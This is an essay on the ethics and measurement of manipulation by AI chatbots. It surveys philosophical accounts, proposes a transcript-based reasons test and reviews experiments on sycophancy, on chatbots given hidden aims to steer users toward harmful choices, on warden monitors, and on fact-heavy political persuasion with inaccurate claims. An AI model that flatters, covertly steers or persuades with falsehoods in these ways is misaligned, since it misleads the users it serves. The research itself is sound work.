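If manipulation isn't simply a loss of autonomy, it may be a defect in how an influence relates to reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulators sometimes offer good reasons, which counts against the obvious version of this idea, that they offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably judge that he had been manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to believe everything he told you.

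Gorin explains this by saying that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything, so they will use a good reason when it works best. In 2018 he defined manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would have been different on a colder day. The plotter's advice was good, but it did not track reasons, because he would have given bad advice if that had served his plan better.

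According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo (2025) locates manipulation's defect in its effect on the target. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Gorin holds only that manipulators need not bypass their targets' reasoning, whereas Renzo holds that they use it, by getting people to reason their way to the manipulator's goal.

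The words "for the wrong reason" apply to the smoker whose chatbot shamed him into quitting. His health gave him an excellent reason to quit, but he quit out of shame. The chatbot can pass the endorsement test because he ended up where he would want to be, though it fails on Renzo's account if the shaming was intentional. Renzo similarly argues that someone who tricks you into achieving your own goal, even with good intentions, has still imposed an end on you, because he hasn't left you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

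The two accounts seem to disagree about the plotter. For Gorin, the plotter manipulates you from the first piece of good advice. On Renzo's definition, it is hard to say how you fell short, since you believed what you had reason to believe, and for the right reasons. Renzo's answer is easier to apply for someone who has to judge individual messages, because nothing in them would reveal the plot.

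### Systems trained on engagement

Both definitions require intention, which is a problem when the influence comes from software. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who opens a social media site called Sharely one evening and sees many photos of her friends at parties. She begins to feel dissatisfied with her evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. Sharely's algorithm is rewarded for the time users spend on the site and the advertisements they click, and it has learned that this sequence works on people like Alice in the evening.

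Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. Manipulators choose a method because it is effective, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares them to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true, whereas liars want people to believe something false. Iago, for example, plans his plot carefully but is indifferent to whether Othello sees any real reasons.

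Sharely seems to fit this description without anyone having to look for intentions in the software. The algorithm is rewarded for minutes and clicks, whether a post informs Alice or makes her miserable. The same is true of a friend's post about a blood drive, if the algorithm showed it because such posts keep people reading. Klenk's account therefore counts against the way Sharely selects posts in general, but does little to help identify the harmful ones. Chatbots are a less clear case because a developer may reward accuracy as well as user approval. Training then favours good reasons to some extent, and one would have to decide how much is enough.

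Klenk also asks what it takes to be manipulated, and answers that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. Othello would have the same complaint against Iago if Iago were a cyborg. He could complain even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, because he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. But if he had got the idea from a bad dream, he would not have been manipulated. On this account, people can be victims of machines that have no intentions. The account offers little help in designing a test, because people disagree about injustice at least as much as about manipulation.

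Pepp and colleagues offer a condition that is easier to check. A behaviour manipulates someone only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps explain why the behaviour occurs. Graff illustrates this with a version of the story in which Alice, still feeling low, gets a message from her friend Brandon asking her to the concert. Her mood may affect her answer, but Brandon would have sent the same message whatever her mood, so he hasn't manipulated her. Sharely, by contrast, shows her the photos and then the advertisement because that sequence gets clicks.

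This condition requires the effect to explain the behaviour, not just to recur. Suppose a chatbot's long answers reliably tire people into agreeing with it. If it writes at length only because it learned from encyclopedias, the tiring effect doesn't explain the length. If its developer rewarded agreement during training, and longer answers got more agreement, the effect does explain the length. But a maths teacher who chooses a proof because it tends to convince students also meets the condition, and she isn't manipulating them. Pepp and colleagues' condition excludes accidental effects, but something else, such as a theory of reasons, has to distinguish the teacher from Sharely.

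Graff objects that people usually can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and that a company shouldn't escape criticism because its algorithm is obscure. But a developer can often explain a tendency even when it can't explain a single output. For example, it could train two copies of a chatbot, one with a reward for agreement and one without, and see whether only the first becomes long-winded. A regulator without access to the training can't run this experiment, so Graff's objection still applies in that case.

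### Graff's return to autonomy

Graff proposes looking for a risk to autonomy instead of a manipulator. An online influence is wrong, on this account, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs that wrong. Graff models this wrong on negligence. A housing company is at fault if its building collapses on its tenants, whatever the company intended, and it is wrong to expose people to asbestos even if nobody can say who will fall ill. A regulator therefore wouldn't need to prove that Sharely harmed Alice in particular. Graff takes no position on whether to call such influence manipulation.

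Graff holds that autonomy has at least two conditions. The first is that a person must be able to act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does. If a dentist bribed her way through dental school, your hope that she will cure your toothache motivates you to visit her, but it isn't a good reason to go. Fake news likewise doesn't give people good reasons, because a falsehood doesn't count in favour of anything.

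The second condition is that a person's reasons fit her wider commitments. Alice has decided to spend some of her evenings learning French. The concert would be fun, which is a real reason to go, and one missed evening does no harm. But if Sharely detects her low mood night after night and offers her something sociable each time, she may never learn French, even though each choice was reasonable on its own. It makes little difference whether the site causes the mood or only responds to it. Graff cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, that described using teenagers' activity to work out when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements.

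Playing on someone's feelings isn't always wrong. Robert Noggle gives the example of a friend who describes starving children vividly so that Noggle will give their suffering its proper weight. Graff thinks this becomes objectionable if the friend knows that Noggle has a limited budget for charity and has decided, after long thought, to give it to wildlife. A social media company doesn't know its users' commitments, but Graff argues that it can still foresee the overall result. Its algorithm exploits moods whenever that is profitable, so the resulting choices would match what users had set out to do only by coincidence.

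Graff doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient criteria for wrongful online influence, and does not offer clear-cut ones. Instead, Graff argues that certain features of an algorithm should "ring alarm bells" and prompt an investigation, which may find nothing wrong. The claims of harm are not yet supported by much measurement. Graff presents the examples as illustrations and acknowledges that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive. A regulator can use this view to decide what to investigate, but someone still has to judge whether a given chatbot influenced people through good reasons.

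### The reasons test

The reasons test is whether the influence worked by offering considerations that really bear on the belief or choice. Its simplest form requires only a transcript and trained readers, or coders, who split the chatbot's messages into separate appeals and judge whether each one is true and supplies a relevant consideration.

Suppose a man wants to cancel his subscription to a language app. He has been learning Polish so that he can talk to his wife's parents. The app's chatbot tries to keep him.

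| What the chatbot tells him | True? | Relevant to cancelling? |
|---|---|---|
| The price will be a third higher if he rejoins later | Yes | Yes |
| He is 20 lessons away from basic conversation | Yes | Yes, given his aim |
| The app has won a design award | Yes | No |
| The whole team will be heartbroken | No | No |
| Most people who stop learning never start again | Yes | Disputed |

Coders also have to identify what the chatbot left out. Before they read the transcript, they could list what a well-informed friend would mention, such as the option to pause the subscription for free. Otherwise a chatbot could pass the test by making a few relevant points and omitting the decisive one.

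Coding the chatbot's appeals shows what it offered, but researchers need an experiment to find out what changed the man's mind. They could randomly assign other customers who want to cancel to hear all of the chatbot's appeals, only the true and relevant ones, or none. Suppose 60% stay after hearing all the appeals, 35% after hearing only the true and relevant ones, and 30% after hearing none. The full set raises the figure by 30 percentage points, while the true and relevant appeals alone raise it by only 5, so the chatbot fails the test even though some of its appeals were good reasons to stay.

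The wording of a statement needs to be checked separately from its truth and relevance. In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor dissuades a patient from a treatment he thinks is futile by truthfully quoting its death rate, knowing that she would still want it if he quoted the survival rate. Coders would have to pass his statement because it is true and relevant. Researchers can test the effect of wording by restating the same facts in other words. If people then choose differently, the facts alone can't explain their choice.

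Testers can also use Gorin's idea of tracking without the word "deliberately". They change the facts and rerun the conversation. In one version the man practises every day, and in another he hasn't opened the app for five months and the local library has a free course. If the chatbot urges him just as strongly to stay in both versions, its advice doesn't track his reasons, however good its arguments look in the first. This test needs no human participants and no theory of the chatbot's intentions.

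### Whose reasons?

The main difficulty is deciding whose standard determines what counts as a good reason. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, examines the three standards Noggle considered when developing his trickery account: an objective standard, the recipient's and the influencer's. Noggle chose the influencer's, so on his account a manipulator leads someone away from what the manipulator thinks is ideal for that person.

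Werner objects with the case of Egon, who is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve Egon's interests. He lies and plays on emotions whenever it suits him, yet if influence is judged by the influencer's own ideals, he never manipulates anyone. A racist school principal who frightens a student from an oppressed group, sincerely believing that fear is good for her, may not count as manipulative either. This standard is even less attractive for chatbots, because it is unclear whether a model has any view of what is ideal for its users, and using the company's view instead would let a company with Egon's outlook approve its own methods.

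Noggle rejected the recipient's standard because influencers often don't know it, and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating someone. A tester can avoid this problem by asking people what matters to them before they talk to the chatbot. The more serious problem is that people can be badly wrong about their reasons. Gorin describes Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism, intending him to kill himself, and Jacques does. By his own standard, Jacques acted on good reasons. Under an objective standard, coders could condemn James for exploiting a terrible mistake, but they would also have to rule on religion and on which emotions suit which situations. Noggle points out that reasonable people often disagree about whether something calls for anger or only annoyance.

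A workable compromise is to judge an appeal's truth by the evidence and its relevance by the person's own aims, recorded beforehand. By this standard, the remaining lessons count as a reason for the man learning Polish, but would not for someone who had lost interest in the language. Testers would add an exception for grave and irreversible harm, to cover people like Jacques. This exception imposes a value on the user, but very few people reject that value, and testers can state it openly.

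Coders will still disagree, and a tester should measure how much. Suppose two coders each judge 100 appeals, each calls 70 of them relevant, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

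A middling figure like this could mean that the coders were careless, that the instructions were vague, or that the coders have different values. To find out, researchers could have the same coders judge some appeals again a month later, and recruit coders from groups that differ in politics, religion and age. If coders repeat their earlier answers and agree within their group but not with other groups, better training won't help. Separate scores for truth and relevance would show which of the two they dispute. Researchers should record appeals that divide the groups as undecided, because a majority vote would only show which group had more coders. Agreement doesn't prove that coders are right, either, because they may share a bias. For example, a panel drawn entirely from the app's marketing department might all agree that a heartbroken team is an excellent reason to stay.

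## Does a person's approval show that an influence was acceptable?

Coders who judge a chatbot's reasons may disagree, so a tester might prefer to ask the users themselves. Their answers will depend on when she asks and how much they know by then. Suppose a man misses his brother's fortieth birthday dinner to finish some work, and his brother stops speaking to him. The man tells a chatbot his side of the story, and it replies that he had every right to stay at work. The tester could measure three things:

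- Satisfaction: whether he is pleased with the conversation when it ends.
- Approval after disclosure: whether he keeps his view once he learns how the chatbot influenced him. She might tell him that it usually sides with whoever is typing, and that it sided with his brother when she gave it his brother's account.
- Approval after reflection: whether he keeps his view after hearing his brother's account and taking a few days to think, which is about as close as she could get to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions.

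The history test relies on approval after disclosure, and the endorsement test on approval after reflection. A chatbot can pass either test and fail the other. If the man learns only that the chatbot would have agreed with his brother just as readily, he may drop his view, and the chatbot fails the history test. But if his brother had moved the dinner at a day's notice, the man would keep his view on reflection, and the chatbot passes the endorsement test. Alternatively, he may not mind the flattery but change his mind when he hears that his brother had planned the evening around him. The chatbot then passes the history test and fails the endorsement test.

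Satisfaction is the easiest of the three to collect, since a company needs only a thumbs-up button. But experiments on flattering and manipulative chatbots show that satisfaction is weak evidence that an influence was acceptable.

### Flattery in quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models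 sided with the writer in 51% of them. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up about 70% of a typical model's answers to the requests for advice.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

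After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated how much they were in the right about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical version. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

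People nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Some described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A label such as "written by AI" therefore isn't enough to satisfy the history test, because people can read it without learning how the influence worked.

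Participants gave all these ratings before learning that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance, so the ratings measure satisfaction. The live experiment also can't show that flattery led anyone away from the view they would hold on reflection, since some participants were probably in the right. And because the researchers compared flattery only with criticism, they can't tell whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite.

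### Studies with other comparisons

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may explain much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams asked different questions.

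Someone may be satisfied with a conversation because it was comforting, and a single rating of the conversation wouldn't reveal that. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In another study, 391 people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

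Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that advice from a sycophantic chatbot can even move people away from their first inclination. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to invest some money. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

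The ordinary chatbot brought two groups with opposite leanings closer together by about 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving roughly half that distance. If people had taken its slanted advice at face value, the groups should have ended up further apart, as 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something useful from slanted advice and allow for the slant they are used to. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate.

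Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. This fits the other results if people like flattery only up to a point. The ordinary chatbot is not unusual. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products of September 2026, and every one gave more reasons for what the user was leaning toward than against it.

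The decisions in the experiment were mostly impersonal, and people may be worse at discounting flattery when the subject is their own conduct. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can flatter people, satisfy them and still improve their decisions. A tester who found that users enjoyed a flattering chatbot would therefore not yet know whether it had misled them.

### Harmful advice that people found helpful

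In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots hidden aims. They assigned 233 people to hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful, such as an excessive purchase or a response based on self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

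One chatbot was neutral and tried to benefit the user. A second had instructions to steer the user covertly towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Decision and chatbot | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Found the chatbot helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
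| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful moves in the financial scenarios, with 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one that had only a hidden aim. In both sets, the hidden aim made harmful moves much more common. The list of tactics added little to the harm, and the chatbots that used it were less popular.

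A favourable helpfulness rating is weak evidence about whether a chatbot had a hidden aim. Suppose a tester knows that a chatbot is equally likely to be the neutral one or the one with only a hidden aim, and a user tells her that it was helpful. In the emotional scenarios, the probability that it had a hidden aim falls from 50% to 86.4 / (86.4 + 87.1), or 49.8%. In the financial scenarios, it falls to 47%. An unfavourable rating would be more informative in the financial scenarios, where it would raise the probability to 84%. But each group had only about 40 people, so that figure is based on roughly five unfavourable ratings for the chatbot with a hidden aim and one for the neutral chatbot.

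No participant could lose money, and the researchers decided which options were best. Some people might have preferred a "harmful" option even with full information, especially for the emotional problems. The experiment shows that people can rate a chatbot as helpful while it steers them towards a choice that the researchers think is bad. It does not show whether the participants would have come to agree with the researchers.

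Ratings from real users suggest a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

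Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had acted on what Claude told them. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. They often expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted stories that Claude had affirmed, and most still expressed belief in them. One possible reason for the difference is that an angry reply soon shows the sender that something went wrong, while a false belief may go uncorrected for years. The researchers could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so they will have missed people who regretted their actions later.

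### Showing people the tactics

To measure approval after disclosure, someone has to reveal the influence. The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did this during the conversation. All 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing high-risk decisions on someone who asked about managing money. For about half, the interface displayed a warning after the chatbot's third reply and labelled each manipulative message. These participants could click on a labelled message to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

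On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the chatbot's ethics and intentions much lower, but their own intention to act on its advice fell less. As in Christman's piano example, they judged the method and the result separately.

After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had not seen the labels, who were less likely to know about the aim already. This is direct evidence that satisfaction can disappear when people learn how an influence worked. However, the researchers did not ask people to rate the promoted belief again at this point. Someone might call the advice biased and still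 hold the belief, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have repudiated it.

The labels were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot itself, which had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.11 at best. An outsider without the company's records would therefore have trouble writing an accurate disclosure.

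Another experiment did measure belief again after a disclosure. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model first persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the persuasion.

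This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct such beliefs, but it doesn't show which theory of autonomy gives the better test, because participants learned about the model's deception and the facts at the same time. Some may have dropped the belief because they resented the deception, and others because they now had better evidence.

### Warnings and honest advice

General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups of the DISARM experiment. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the labels would also make people reject good advice from an honest one. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it suspects manipulation. The warden can't see the chatbot's instructions or block its messages.

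In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions: whom to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. Their chatbot had a hidden aim in two of the decisions and was honest in the other two. The manipulative chatbots achieved their aim 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the chatbot it monitored.

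The warden also reduced the success rate of honest chatbots by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it flagged sound advice about average returns as potentially manipulative, which encouraged some cautious users to choose a worse fund. The harm was less clear in the file-sharing task, where users who heeded the warnings often offered the honest assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder.

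Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative chatbot, and spoils about 9 good ones in every 100 conversations with an honest chatbot. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 0.197). The threshold would be lower if manipulated users typically lose more than users who ignore good advice. The estimate is rough because the experiment was small, but it suggests that a warden suits a sales chatbot with a known commission better than an assistant that is nearly always honest.

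A warden's warnings also influence the people who receive them. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, but they had no way to tell its false alarms from its correct warnings. Their trust therefore can't show that the warden was accurate, just as users' satisfaction can't show that a chatbot is honest.

### Consequences for the theories

These results count most against taking people's present endorsement at face value. Frankfurt could reply that enjoying a conversation is different from having a second-order volition. But if a chatbot has just convinced a man that he was right about the birthday dinner, he may well want that conviction to guide him. Asking about his higher-order desires a minute later would probably get the same answer as a satisfaction survey.

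Historical theories give a better account of this, because the DISARM experiment shows that people rate advice lower once they know what was behind it. But the experiments don't resolve Weimer's objection that the influence may already have changed the person judging it, since participants had held their new belief for only a few minutes. Nobody has shown that disclosure works equally well on the Claude users who reorganised their lives around a conspiracy theory.

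The evidence for the endorsement test is the most indirect. Sabour and colleagues used their own opinion of the best option, and Cheng and colleagues used the verdict of a Reddit forum. Neither is the person's own view after informed reflection. The tasks with correct answers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment come closer to that view, since most people would presumably endorse the correct answer if they had the information and time to find it. On those tasks, the ordinary sycophantic chatbot passes the endorsement test on average.

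A reasons theorist can criticise flattery without asking users whether they approve of it. Telling the man "You had every right" gives him no consideration relevant to his quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, an omission that coders could detect in a transcript. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did, so coders should probably pay more attention to missing arguments than to compliments.

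### Measuring all three in the same people

Averages from separate groups can't show whether one kind of approval can replace another. Suppose 50% of users in one group keep their choice after disclosure, and 50% in another group keep theirs after reflection. The history and endorsement tests could give the same result for nearly everyone, if the same sort of people keep their choice in both groups, or opposite results for everyone, if the people who would accept the method are exactly those who would reject the choice on reflection. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people both questions.

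Researchers could use a decision for which they can assemble good evidence, such as choosing a phone contract. Participants would record their needs and first preference, talk to either an honest chatbot or one with a hidden aim, then choose a contract and rate their satisfaction. Half would next learn how their chatbot worked and, a few days later, read a balanced file of evidence about the contracts. The other half would read the evidence first and learn about the chatbot a few days later. After each step, participants would say whether they still wanted the contract. Once they knew the chatbot's methods, they would also say whether they objected to them. A further group would receive neither the disclosure nor the evidence, to show how much people change their minds without prompting.

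Varying the order matters because someone who has just learned of a hidden aim may read the evidence more suspiciously. The answers after the first step don't have this problem, so researchers can use them to estimate how much the order changed the later ones. They can again use the honest chatbot to measure how much disclosure alone puts people off. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 for the five groups described here, which is fewer than Cheng and colleagues recruited.

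If almost everyone who rejects the contract after disclosure also rejects it after reading the evidence, and vice versa, testers can use whichever measurement is easier. Disclosure takes minutes but needs the company's records. Assembling fair evidence takes longer, but outsiders can do it. If many people keep the contract after reading the evidence but reject it after disclosure, or vice versa, the theories disagree about real users as well as philosophers' examples. The experiment would show how often this happens, but not which answer should decide whether the chatbot manipulated someone, because that depends on whether manipulation is objectionable for its method or for its result.

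## Does persuasion by facts respect rational agency?

A chatbot that changes people's minds with evidence seems to treat them as rational. Unlike flattery, a statistic about road deaths or cancer screening gives them something to check. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Large experiments have found that language models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. This doesn't establish that most AI persuasion is innocent, because some of those claims are false, and even true claims can mislead people if the speaker selects them to favour one side.

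### Packing a conversation with claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

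The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences). Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

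That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident. With only eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions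 differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage.

In the combinations of model, training and instruction that persuaded best, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore received roughly three times as many accurate claims as average (15.5 against 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 against 0.9).

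The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, and telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. The fabrication instruction was a weak test, though, since it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model which needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones. False claims can still do harm if people believe them, even if they are no more persuasive than true ones.

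The number of claims also makes it hard for people to inspect them, which Simon's definition requires. If a conversation with 25 claims lasted the average nine minutes, the participant had about 22 seconds for each, including typing time. People can look claims up afterwards, but influence that works by presenting more claims than anyone can check comes close to wearing down their judgment.

### Voters in three countries

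In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Waldron summarises the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the previous two elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

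PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in participants' opinions remained when the researchers contacted them again weeks later. In the UK experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Here too, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the models to be fact-based, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A tester who counts false claims should therefore expect to fail one side's chatbots more often, and will need fact-checkers whom both sides trust. Lin and colleagues used politically balanced groups of ordinary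 people to confirm their result.

These effects do not show that models persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations), though results varied widely between studies. A larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments and found no difference in effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. However, the seven studies used models no newer than Claude 3.7, and Simon mentions a recent experiment in which chatbots beat experienced campaigners at getting people to part with their money.

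Tarsney's argument that AI needs stricter standards than people do relies partly on AI becoming much better at misleading, so the comparison with humans matters there. The comparison doesn't help decide whether a particular chatbot manipulates anyone, because a good argument ought to persuade people too.

### Did the evidence do the work?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model's evidence might have caused the drop, but so might the attention the believers received or their respect for a machine.

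Later experiments tried to separate these explanations. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people. The dialogue still worked when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when they told the model to persuade without using counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether the messenger mattered in an experiment with 955 people. The arguments worked even on people who thought a human expert was making them, so deference to a machine can't be the whole explanation.

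Personal relevance may matter as well. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 789 Americans recruited in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some thought the attempt was faked, and others thought it was an inside job. Talking to a model reduced these beliefs compared with a group who either read a fact sheet or chatted about something else. The model could respond to each person's own reasons for suspicion, which a fact sheet can't do.

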